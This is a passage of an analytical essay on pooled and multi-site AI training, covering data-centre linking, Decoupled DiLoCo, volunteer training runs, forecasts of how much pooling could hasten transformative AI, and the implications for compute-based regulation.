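1,000 exchanges × 28 milliseconds = 28 seconds

The simulation runs at least 28 times slower than a real brain, however fast the computers are, so simulating one day takes at least four weeks. With thousands of machines, each round lasts until the slowest message arrives, so the actual slowdown would probably be greater.

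One millisecond is a reasonable assumption, but the interval depends on how engineers divide the brain among machines. Signals take time to travel between neurons, so two machines can work independently for as long as the shortest delay between a neuron on one and a neuron on the other. NEST, a widely used neural simulator, uses this principle, and the shortest delays in its models are often between 0.1 and 1 millisecond. With an interval of 0.1 milliseconds, the simulation would run at least 280 times slower than real time.

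Longer intervals are possible if each machine holds a whole region of the brain and only long nerve fibres run between machines. If the shortest delay along those fibres were 10 milliseconds, the simulation would run only 2.8 times slower than real time. A data centre could hold a whole region, but a home computer couldn't. Dividing the brain's 86 billion neurons among 280,000 machines, the number of graphics cards in Folding@home at its peak, would give each machine about 300,000 neurons, many with close neighbours on other machines.

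A slow simulation could still be useful to neuroscientists for experiments that are impossible on a living brain, but it would be much less useful for doing a person's work. If one data centre could run a complete simulation, however, several data centres could run separate copies without exchanging signals.

The table compares these workloads with the main forms of pretraining.

| Workload | Data exchanged | Tolerance of delay | Fit for pooling |
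|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with standard data parallelism | A full gradient at every step | Very low | Poor |
| Pretraining with rare exchanges | A compressed pseudo-gradient every 20 to 40 minutes | Minutes | Good for servers, poor for most homes |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | New weights in, text out | Several rounds of updates | Good for servers; homes need small models and compressed updates |
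| Updating weights in reinforcement learning | Gradients at every step | Very low | Poor; best kept in one cluster |
| Generating data with separate copies of a model | The weights once, then text | Hours or days | Very good if the model fits on each machine |
| Running one model split among machines | Kilobytes per token at each link | Low, since every token waits | Possible at a few tokens per second |
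| Simulating one brain split among machines | Signals about every simulated millisecond | Almost none at real-time speed | Poor, except for slow research simulations |

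## Linking one company's data centres

A company with several data centres can lay enough fibre between them to avoid the bandwidth limits of home connections. Its difficulty is finding enough power, land and cooling for all its chips in one place.

### Why companies look beyond one site

Epoch AI expects training clusters to draw 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, has said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but five would "take some work". Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build expensive equipment for one huge customer that might go bankrupt. They could more easily find new customers for several smaller sites.

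Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for putting two linked AI data centres so far apart. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, adds cooling as a reason and reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join data centres in different regions.

A single site can still hold a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta has 769,000 H100-equivalents and 636 megawatts of computing equipment. That is about two and a half times the computing power of the largest sites of December 2025.

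### Ten gigawatts across 23 sites

Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run starts from 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States that have capacity to spare. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, runs only when local demand peaks and produces 2% of what it could in a year. Data centres beside the 23 plants could draw a total of just over 10 gigawatts, but they would have to cut back when the grid needed the power. Epoch AI cites an estimate that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres that cut back for 22 hours a year.

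The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips, enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters that uses 4 trillion of them for each token and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run would take about 1.8 million updates, with 4.8 seconds of computing for each.

The sites combine their gradients at every update, as in ordinary data parallelism. They sit on a ring of fibre 4,800 kilometres long and send data both ways around it, so each link carries roughly one full gradient in each direction. Each link has a capacity of 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) per second, and a signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring:

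72 × 10^12 numbers × 16 bits ÷ (6 × 10^15 bits per second) + 0.024 seconds ≈ 0.22 seconds

Even if the chips did nothing during the exchange, this would add less than five days to the 100-day run.

One of these links would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. It would still be cheap compared with everything else the company had to buy:

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
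| Fibre, including installation | 4,800 km | $290 million |
| Switches | About 240 at each site | $120 million |
| Data-centre construction | 10 gigawatts | $90 billion |
| Racks of AI chips | 51,000 | $150 billion |

Epoch AI's $410 million for the network is less than 0.5% of the construction cost, but it excludes the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. Each link would need about 7,500 channels of 800 Gbit/s, with a transceiver at each end, which comes to 345,000 transceivers for the whole ring. At an assumed $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion. The network would then cost about five times Epoch AI's figure, but still less than 1% of the total for buildings and chips.

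The batch size matters more than the cost of fibre. Epoch AI estimates a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from research on how the critical batch size grows with training data. DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. If batches couldn't grow beyond that, each update would take only 0.27 seconds to compute, and a 0.22-second exchange would lengthen the run by about 80% unless the two overlapped. The company would then need much more bandwidth or less frequent exchanges. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, exchanging once every 100 steps would cut the required capacity to about 60 terabits per second, less than a third of what MAREA carries.

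Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can before they spread a run out like this. Long links add points of failure and complicate the software, and fibre that crosses state lines needs many permits. A single cluster is also a safer investment because it can run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, has designed a site in Wyoming that could grow from 1.8 to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks that above 10 gigawatts, companies will prefer to link sites that each draw between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. It concludes that a shortage of power at individual sites is unlikely to slow the growth of AI training much.

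### Training that doesn't wait

A run on millions of chips would also have frequent hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds, and any of these failures can halt ordinary training.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* limits the damage by dividing the chips into independent groups, called learners, each with its own replica. The original DiLoCo required all the replicas to finish before an exchange, but now a central program called the syncer combines whatever is ready. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, which Google considers more stable than the AI chips.

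As in Streaming DiLoCo, the learners exchange one fragment of the weights at a time, here one of 24 at each step. The syncer waits for a quorum of learners to report, allows a short grace window for others, then merges the versions it has and sends out the result. The learners keep training throughout. If one stalls, the others carry on without it, and it picks up the missed updates when it recovers. A learner that has been away for a long time copies the current weights from a healthy one.

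Learners may have done different amounts of work when the syncer merges their weights, so it counts some more than others:

influence = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

Suppose a healthy learner processes 24 million tokens in 24 steps, which gives it an influence of 24. A slower learner completes only 12 steps of the same size, so it processes 12 million tokens and has an influence of 12. A third learner takes all 24 steps but has lost half its chips, so it also processes 12 million tokens. Its influence is only 6 because each step used a smaller and therefore noisier batch.

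This arrangement lets a company combine different generations of chips. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight learners with two types of TPU chips, some of them 18% slower than others, and added random delays. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips spent 84% of their time on useful work. With a quorum of one and no grace window, they were busy all the time, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0% without making the chips wait.

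### How much the learners gain

Google simulated clusters much larger than those it used in its experiments. The table shows the share of chip time that went into useful training when each chip failed once a year on average.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism that stops for each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Data parallelism that continues with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
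| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares the 88% for 1.2 million chips with 27%. The fairer comparison is with 58%, because Google already has software that lets a run continue on the remaining chips when some fail. The researchers also assumed a failure rate that they describe as aggressive.

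The failures did little harm to the models. Google trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens while simulating the failures of a cluster with 1.2 million chips. The model averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for one trained normally without failures. Models with 9 billion parameters also scored about the same with either method. But a small model did slightly worse with 16 learners than with 8.

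A company can also use the method to borrow chips that are free for only part of the day. In another test, a run started with four learners and gained four more during periods that covered half the computing. Training took 75% as long as it did with four learners throughout, which is the shortest time possible if none is lost. Ordinary data parallelism took 102% as long, because bringing in new chips and sending gradients over slow links used up all the time saved.

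Decoupled DiLoCo also moves much less data between sites than ordinary data parallelism. In simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model with one second of computing per step, it needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth to keep chips in eight data centres busy 95% of the time when it sent 4-bit numbers, while ordinary data parallelism needed 198 Gbit/s.

Google then trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions. According to Douillard, the connections ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing links between data centres can often provide. The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in one place, and over 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. The *Decoupled DiLoCo* paper calls the comparison with conventional training "somewhat contrived", since a company planning a large conventional run would arrange for more bandwidth. The result is less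 useful as evidence of that speedup than as evidence that Google can use spare chips in distant places without preparing a network first.

### What companies have trained across sites

Google has trained leading models across several sites since at least the first Gemini. *Multicluster training* quotes Thomas Kurian, head of Google Cloud, as saying that Gemini was trained "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Each group of 4,096 chips held one copy of the model, and the groups synchronised at every step. The sites may have been close together. Based on the computing that Gemini 2.5 probably needed, Epoch AI suspects that Google trained it in two to four neighbouring buildings.

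Nvidia has tested a longer link with Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters. Training split between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart ran at over 96% of the speed measured with 3,072 chips in one data centre. This shows that a large model can be trained over such a distance, though frontier runs use far more than 3,072 chips.

Core Automation reportedly went much further in November 2026, when it trained a model of about 32 billion parameters across two clusters some 9,000 miles apart. The link between them carried 25 Gbit/s. A full 16-bit gradient for a model of that size is 64 gigabytes, so exchanging one would take about 20 seconds:

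32 × 10^9 numbers × 16 bits ÷ (25 × 10^9 bits per second) ≈ 20 seconds

A signal takes only about 0.07 seconds to travel 9,000 miles through fibre, so bandwidth is a much bigger obstacle than distance. A training run over this link would spend most of its time waiting if it exchanged full gradients every few seconds, but the link could easily handle infrequent or compressed exchanges. It has less than a hundred-thousandth of the capacity of the links in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, so a company could rent such a link without building its own network.

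Microsoft has announced the most ambitious plans. It opened its Atlanta data centre in October 2025 and said the following month that a fast fibre network linked the centre to another Fairwater site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire. The network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre and will eventually connect more sites. Microsoft says the linked sites can finish training jobs in weeks instead of months, and will serve OpenAI as well as its own teams.

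But the announcement doesn't name any model trained across the two sites. In it, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". The Wisconsin site was also unfinished at the time, and Microsoft completed its first data centre there only in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). The fibre link exists, but as far as the public record shows, a frontier training run across both sites is still only planned.

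Google's use of its larger multi-site clusters is similarly uncertain. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, predicted that four Google campuses around Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, would together form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. It based this on construction and fibre upgrades, which show what Google could do with the sites but not that it has trained one model across all of them. Douillard does not say that Google has used Decoupled DiLoCo for a Gemini model either.

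Smaller companies can now buy linked clusters too. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart and presents their chips to customers as a single cluster. Customers can train across both sites without recruiting volunteers or owning any fibre.

### Who benefits from cheaper communication

Methods that reduce communication help a company with good fibre between its data centres proportionally less than they help a pool, but the company has far more chips to apply them to.

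In Google's simulation with 150,000 chips, changing to eight learners raised the share of time spent on useful work from 88% to 98%, which is equivalent to having 15,000 more chips doing useful work. The optimistic estimate for a pool of home graphics cards was 8,500 H100-equivalents. If each of Google's chips were as fast as an H100, this software change at one company would add more computing power than the whole home pool.

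A company can also use the methods more easily than a pool can. It can divide its chips into a few very large learners, which avoids most of the loss in quality that comes with many small replicas. It trusts all its chips, so it doesn't have to check for false updates, and it doesn't need to persuade owners to take part. The methods also make older chips and idle capacity, which a pool might hope to attract, useful for the company's own runs.

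Each site still needs powerful machines, even when training requires less bandwidth. With eight sites and five seconds of computing per step, the 5-billion-parameter model needed only 0.17 Gbit/s between sites, about three times the median home upload speed. But if the eight sites shared a batch of 4 million tokens, each would have to do 3 × 10^15 useful FLOP/s to finish its part in five seconds. That would take about eight H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, or one data-centre server.

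## How much sooner pooled computing could bring transformative AI

To bring transformative AI forward directly, a pool would have to put more compute behind one model than any company does. Pooled runs are far from that. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest pooled run had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while companies' frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. Pooled runs were still about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends had continued, pooled runs would have caught up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

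Epoch AI doubted that pools could grow for that long. Based on Folding@home's peak and the value of Bitcoin miners' equipment, it estimated that the largest pools could become 30 to 3,000 times faster, which with longer runs would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much training compute. It concluded that the current growth could last another 3 to 6 years. But at 20-fold growth a year, pools would reach a 50-fold increase in 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase in 2.8. Epoch AI may have used the wrong rate, since its longer times fit fourfold growth a year, which is how fast pooled runs were gaining on frontier runs. The 50-fold estimate is also generous, because the stricter count of Folding@home's machines gives about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, only ten times the compute of Covenant-72B.

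Epoch AI expects pools to run short of machines before they run short of bandwidth. INTELLECT-1's servers exchanged an 8-bit number for every weight. Sending 4-bit numbers for a quarter of the weights would cut the traffic eightfold and allow a model eight times as large, which under Chinchilla scaling takes 64 times as much compute. Exchanging data while the servers keep computing might allow the model to double in size again. With all these changes, a pool could do a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, though nobody has tried them together at that scale. Covenant-72B had seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 but trained on only slightly more text, so it used eight times as much compute rather than the fifty times that Chinchilla scaling would imply.

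### Pooled runs in 2026

Growth has been much slower than 20-fold a year recently. The table estimates each run's compute as 6 × parameters × tokens and compares it with a 20-fold trend that starts from INTELLECT-1. (For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues give a slightly higher figure, 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP.)

| Run | Date | Training compute, FLOP | 20-fold trend at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 6 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^22 |
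| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 6.9 × 10^24 |

The compute used in the largest pooled training run grew eightfold in about 16 months, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than the growth in frontier runs. Growth looks slower when measured from Consilience 40B, which Epoch AI had already counted in December 2025. Covenant-72B used only two thirds more compute than Consilience 40B, and there seem to be no published figures for a larger pooled run since.

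Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a test in which the company Macrocosmos split a model with 100 billion parameters among 48 individual A100 chips in five American data centres. Cruz calls it the largest pretraining run yet over the open internet, and it probably was by number of parameters. But Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so it used only about 7 × 10^20 FLOP. The chips processed about 9,000 tokens per second. At that speed, training on the Chinchilla-optimal 2 trillion tokens for a model of this size would take about seven years.

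Cruz also argues that this approach makes large models cheaper to train. The 16 A100s that hold one copy of the model rent for $20 an hour, compared with about $50 for a Covenant peer's eight B200s. Taking part is therefore cheaper with the A100s, but the eight B200s have about 3.6 times the rated speed of the 16 A100s, so each operation costs less on the B200s.

Contributors can also take turns improving a model. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition held from June to August 2026 on the part of the Bittensor network that had trained Covenant-72B. Each contributor trained the current best model alone, by any method, and submitted the result as a challenger. A challenger replaced the best model only if it predicted a sample of text measurably better. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 contests.

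This approach avoids the bandwidth problem because nobody has to exchange gradients. However, it wastes the work of the losing challengers, and the model can improve only as fast as one contributor can improve it. The winning model scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many parameters. Better training data may explain much of the gap, but the developers haven't identified their 12 datasets or said whether they checked them for benchmark questions. They also haven't published the total compute. One pass through the pool of text used for the contests, roughly 4 trillion tokens, would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of Covenant-72B's total.

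A single donor has supplied more computing power than any pool. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced an open research model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and trains on 18 trillion tokens. The training run takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. The foundation of Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, donated the computing power.

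### The gap to frontier runs

Pooled training runs have not closed the gap with the largest known runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP to train, according to Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, an article first published by The New York Times. That is about 2,000 times as much as Covenant-72B, a pooled run. A year earlier, the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times as much as the pooled run Consilience 40B.

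Frontier runs may be growing more slowly too. Epoch AI puts their growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, with a likely range of four to six. Bhatia gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra over about three years implies growth of around 3.5-fold a year, though this covers only one company.

Some leading models also need much less compute than the largest runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the statement and adds that many used far less. Covenant-72B would be within a factor of about 200 of such models in compute. However, a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, thinks that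 Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Pools lag less in model quality than in compute because they also benefit from progress in data and training methods. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, took about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B, yet *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a standard language model that would have pleased its users in 2023 or 2024.

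### From compute to a date

Forecasts based on compute estimate how much training compute transformative AI would take and when a developer will be able and willing to use that much. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this approach well known. Cotra took rough reference points from biology, including the computation a human brain does while growing up (something like 10^24 FLOP) and the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history (perhaps 10^41 FLOP). Cotra spread probabilities over much of this range, then projected cheaper chips, larger budgets and algorithms that need less compute. The median estimate for transformative AI was around 2050.

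The time that pooling saves depends little on how much compute transformative AI requires. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 10^28, 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP are equally likely to be enough to train it. If the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP and runs grow fivefold a year, companies will reach those levels in about 1.4, 4.3 and 7.2 years. If pooling doubled the size of every run, they would reach them in about 1.0, 3.9 and 6.7 years. Each date is about five months earlier, so the whole forecast shifts earlier by the same amount.

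In general, if pooling multiplies the largest run by m, and the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, then

years saved = ln m ÷ ln g

If pooled computing makes a training run m times as large, it brings that run forward by the time companies would otherwise have taken to grow their runs m-fold. The table applies this to several additions of compute, with runs growing fivefold and 3.5-fold a year. The first four rows start from a data centre that does 3 × 10^20 useful FLOP/s, and the last two from one with 300,000 H100-equivalents.

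| Addition | m | Time saved, g = 5 | Time saved, g = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second data centre of the same size | 2 | 5 months | 7 months |
| Folding@home's peak, x86 count | 1.008 | 1.8 days | 2.4 days |
| Folding@home's peak, stricter native count | 1.0018 | 10 hours | 12 hours |
| Optimistic pool of home graphics cards | 1.011 | 2.6 days | 3.3 days |
| All the world's AI chips in one run, December 2025 | 52 | 2.5 years | 3.2 years |
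| The same, with a sixfold loss of efficiency | 8.7 | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The pessimistic estimate for home graphics cards would save about half a minute.

Larger data centres have barely changed the estimate of how much time pooling all the world's chips would save. Microsoft's site in Atlanta has 769,000 H100-equivalents. If the world's stock has doubled since December 2025, it is now about 41 times as large as that site's. Using all of that stock for one training run would save 2.3 years if no efficiency were lost, or 1.2 years if efficiency fell by a factor of six.

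Progress in algorithms shortens all these times. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year (an assumed figure), effective compute grows 15-fold a year rather than fivefold. Doubling the largest run would then save three months instead of five.

### Why pools would rarely add to a frontier run

The table is generous to pooled computing because it counts the extra machines as part of the leading company's run. A volunteer pool would normally train its own model. If that model gets less effective compute than the frontier run, the pool doesn't bring the date forward directly. For example, two separate runs of 10^27 FLOP don't produce a model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

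A separate pool with a sixfold loss of efficiency would need 1.8 million H100-equivalents to match a site with 300,000. That was 11% of the world's AI chips in December 2025. Matching Microsoft's Atlanta site would take 4.6 million. The pool would bring transformative AI sooner only if its effective compute exceeded that of the frontier run. With twice the frontier run's effective compute, it would save five months, as would adding one data centre the size of the frontier site.

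Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Many of the remaining chips already do AI work, such as answering users' questions or training other companies' models, and moving them to a single run would interrupt that work. If a pool could get all the chips outside the five leading developers, assumed here to be half the world's stock, transformative AI would arrive about 11 months sooner, after accounting for the sixfold loss. A pool with only a tenth of those chips would save no time.

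Companies also choose not to put all their computing power into a single training run. At the monthly rate estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest site could do about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than GPT-6 Astra's training took. Lee expects a single Microsoft site to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so a company with more chips won't necessarily train a larger model.

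Running for longer can't make up for a small pool either. The network that trained Covenant-72B would take about 370 years to match the computing that went into GPT-6 Astra. The pool of home graphics cards, on the optimistic estimate, would take a little over nine years. If frontier runs kept growing at their recent rate, they would be more than two million times larger by then.

### Could Folding@home have trained GPT-3?

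In 2020 the comparison was far more favourable to volunteers. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

This takes about a day and a half at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the figure usually given for Folding@home's peak, or a week using the stricter native count.

By the stricter count, the volunteers' machines could have done nearly 15 times GPT-3's training compute in 100 days. Under the formula, a 15-fold increase corresponded to about 1.7 years of progress. This is consistent with the later release of GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022 and took about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a little over half of what the machines could have done in those 100 days. If the machines had been able to work as one cluster, a model with GPT-3.5's compute could have existed about two years earlier.

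The volunteers' cards couldn't have worked that way, first because they had too little memory. Training GPT-3 takes about 2.8 terabytes for the weights, gradients and optimiser data, so a single copy would fill 700 cards with 4 GB each. One layer needs 29 GB, so several volunteers would have had to share each layer through tensor parallelism, the method most sensitive to slow links.

Even if every volunteer's graphics card could have held a full copy of GPT-3, ordinary data parallelism would have required each volunteer to send about 700 gigabytes per training step. That takes 26 hours at 60 Mbit/s, and most home connections in 2020 were slower. With OpenAI's batches of 3.2 million tokens, training took about 94,000 steps, so these transfers alone would have taken 280 years at 60 Mbit/s.

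The methods that now reduce network traffic between computers did not exist in usable form until recently. Google published DiLoCo in 2023, and Pluralis introduced its method for compressing the signals passed between a model's layers in 2025. Ryabinin and Gusev had proposed training across volunteers' PCs by 2020, but they tested their system on only four graphics cards.

Even a working system would have had little time to train GPT-3 before OpenAI, which published the model in May 2020, about six weeks after the peak. The gain would have come from training a larger model. GPT-3.5 also drew on two more years of research, which extra machines would not have supplied.

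Volunteers are unlikely to get a similar chance again, because one of the largest data centres now does, by the stricter count, more than 500 times as much useful computing as Folding@home at its peak could have done for AI training.

### Indirect effects

Pooling could still speed up progress without producing the largest model, most plausibly through better algorithms. Researchers who must use slow links find ways to train with less communication, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* predicts that large companies will quickly adopt any such method that helps them. As an illustration of the possible gain, the chip time that Decoupled DiLoCo recovered in Google's simulations would, at fivefold growth, save about 24 days with 150,000 chips and three months with 1.2 million.

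Pooled computing is only partly responsible for such methods, though, because Google developed DiLoCo itself. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta work on them partly to cope with failures and reuse older chips, so the companies would probably have developed many of them without volunteers.

Pools could also let more people experiment. Small experiments suit scattered machines because each experiment can run separately, and together they can use more compute than training the final model. Before Orion-100B, Macrocosmos ran over 700 experiments on models with 1.5 billion parameters, using almost 15 trillion tokens in total. These experiments took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 200 times as much as the final demonstration.

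However, even the optimistic pool of home cards, 8,500 H100-equivalents, is only about half a per cent of what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. More experimenters would therefore matter mainly if they produced good ideas that the leading companies had missed. Outside researchers can also get chips without pooling, by renting them or, like Marin, receiving them as a gift.

Open models could help researchers who cannot afford to train their own. Pools currently add little to what these researchers can use, because companies have released models trained with much more compute. Llama 3 70B took 13 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B, and DeepSeek-V3 took about seven times as much. Pooled models would matter more if those companies stopped releasing their weights, a possibility that *Distributed and Decentralised Training* raises. Even then, people could keep using the models already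 released, so a pool would have to improve on those.

Pools may have an advantage in using private data. People and organisations hold large amounts of it, such as conversations, recordings from security cameras and measurements from cars, and many don't want to hand it to an AI company. In a pool, each owner could train on their own data and share only the resulting changes to the model. This would help most if good data became scarcer than chips. But it would make cheating harder to detect. Covenant's validator, for example, couldn't have tested a peer's update on text it wasn't allowed to see. Changes to a model can also reveal some of the data used to make them, so owners would need further protection.

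Pools can also generate training data for others, as in SYNTHETIC-2. But the companies can do the same on their own spare chips, so a pool again adds only in proportion to its size.

### If data-centre growth slows

Under the formula, pooling saves more time when frontier runs grow slowly, because growth alone would take longer to supply the same extra compute. The table shows this for a doubling of the largest run and for a 10% addition.

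| Growth of frontier runs per year | Time saved by doubling | Time saved by adding 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5 months | 3 weeks |
| 2.9-fold | 8 months | 5 weeks |
| 1.5-fold | 1.7 years | 3 months |
| 1.1-fold | 7.3 years | 1 year |

Growth in training compute will probably slow even if companies keep buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of this growth since 2018, and that their contribution could end after 2027. Developers can't keep extending their runs, because a run that takes too long will be outperformed by one that starts later with better chips and methods. Without the contribution from longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to about 2.9-fold. Companies could compensate by using more chips at once, including chips spread over several sites.

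Whether a slowdown would help pools catch up depends on its cause. If companies couldn't get enough power in one place, they could link several of their own data centres. Home computers use existing grid connections, but they need more electricity for the same work. Matching a site with 300,000 H100-equivalents would take about 1.8 million RTX 4090s. At half a kilowatt per PC, they would draw about 0.9 gigawatts, nearly four times as much as the computing equipment at a modern site of that capacity.

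A chip shortage would help pools by keeping older cards useful for longer. But it would also raise the rent that every card with enough memory could earn. Owners would therefore give up more income by donating, and a pool that paid them would have to compete with companies that urgently needed chips.

Legal or voluntary limits could make a bigger difference if they restrained the largest developers but not pools. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses one such proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Laboratories would each adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text, and would not pass a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, supports working on shared measures but sees drawbacks in relying on text prediction.

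If all the leading companies stopped at GPT-6 Astra's level of compute, pooled runs growing fivefold a year from Covenant-72B would reach that level after 4.7 years, towards the end of 2030. At 20-fold a year, they would take two and a half years. The top of Epoch AI's range for future pools, 5,000 times as much compute, would be just enough to reach it, but that assumes a network on the scale of Bitcoin mining. Pools would therefore still be far behind after a pause of a year or two, but anyone planning a pause of five or ten years would have to take them into account. Better algorithms could shorten the wait, particularly if companies kept publishing their research during the pause.

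### Rules that depend on large data centres

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on frontier training taking place in a few large, conspicuous data centres. Officials can find these sites, ask who is using them and, if necessary, have them switched off. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that both multi-site and pooled training could weaken this approach.

Some rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. If the compute used in pooled runs grew fivefold a year, a run would exceed the threshold in early 2028. It would still be far from the frontier, but regulators would have to decide whether to hold responsible the people who wrote the software, those who ran the validator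 or everyone who lent a machine.

An organisation could also try to hide a large training run by dividing it among several cloud providers, so that each saw only a modest job. Training methods that need little communication make this easier. Providers might notice that the jobs kept exchanging data with the same internet addresses, but they would have to share information to recognise the pattern. INTELLECT-1's servers exchanged data only about once every 38 minutes, and an operator who wanted to avoid detection could make the exchanges less frequent or less regular.

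Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* presents a more relaxed view. In it, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, even when all of each company's sites are counted together. Governments could therefore watch those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already record which customers rent a lot of computing power. It would also be hard to build many data centres in secret, because of the construction and the fibre between them. The article adds that reinforcement learning could weaken this argument, because it needs less communication and so less conspicuous infrastructure.

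Anthropic's statement about compute may weaken it further. About 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Many more organisations could obtain that many chips than could build one of the largest sites. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN worries that this undermines international agreements to publish advances in algorithms and rely on monitoring large clusters for safety. The concern is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to single owners of medium-sized data centres as to pools, because those owners could train such a model without the losses and delays of the public internet.

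Money would be a more immediate obstacle for pools. At $2.50 an hour for each H100, that run would cost about $170 million. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* estimated in 2025 that the main start-ups in pooled training had raised about $145 million in total, which would not have covered it. A network that pays in its own tokens could raise more, as Bitcoin did, but it would attract attention long before it had enough chips.

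A pool could eventually be difficult to switch off. In a network with no central server, machines would find one another, share the work and replace any that left, and officials would have no single operator to contact. No training system was this decentralized by 2025, though several developers were aiming for it. Covenant-72B depended on one company's storage service and a validator, and Pluralis-8B depended on Pluralis's own servers. A court order against the operator of any of these could have stopped the training run that relied on it.

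Chips remain the easiest part of the system to control, because pooled training uses at least as many of them as ordinary training. Export controls would limit a pool's access to advanced chips just as they limit a company's. They would have little effect on graphics cards already in people's homes, but those cards could not match a frontier run for many years even if most of their owners took part.
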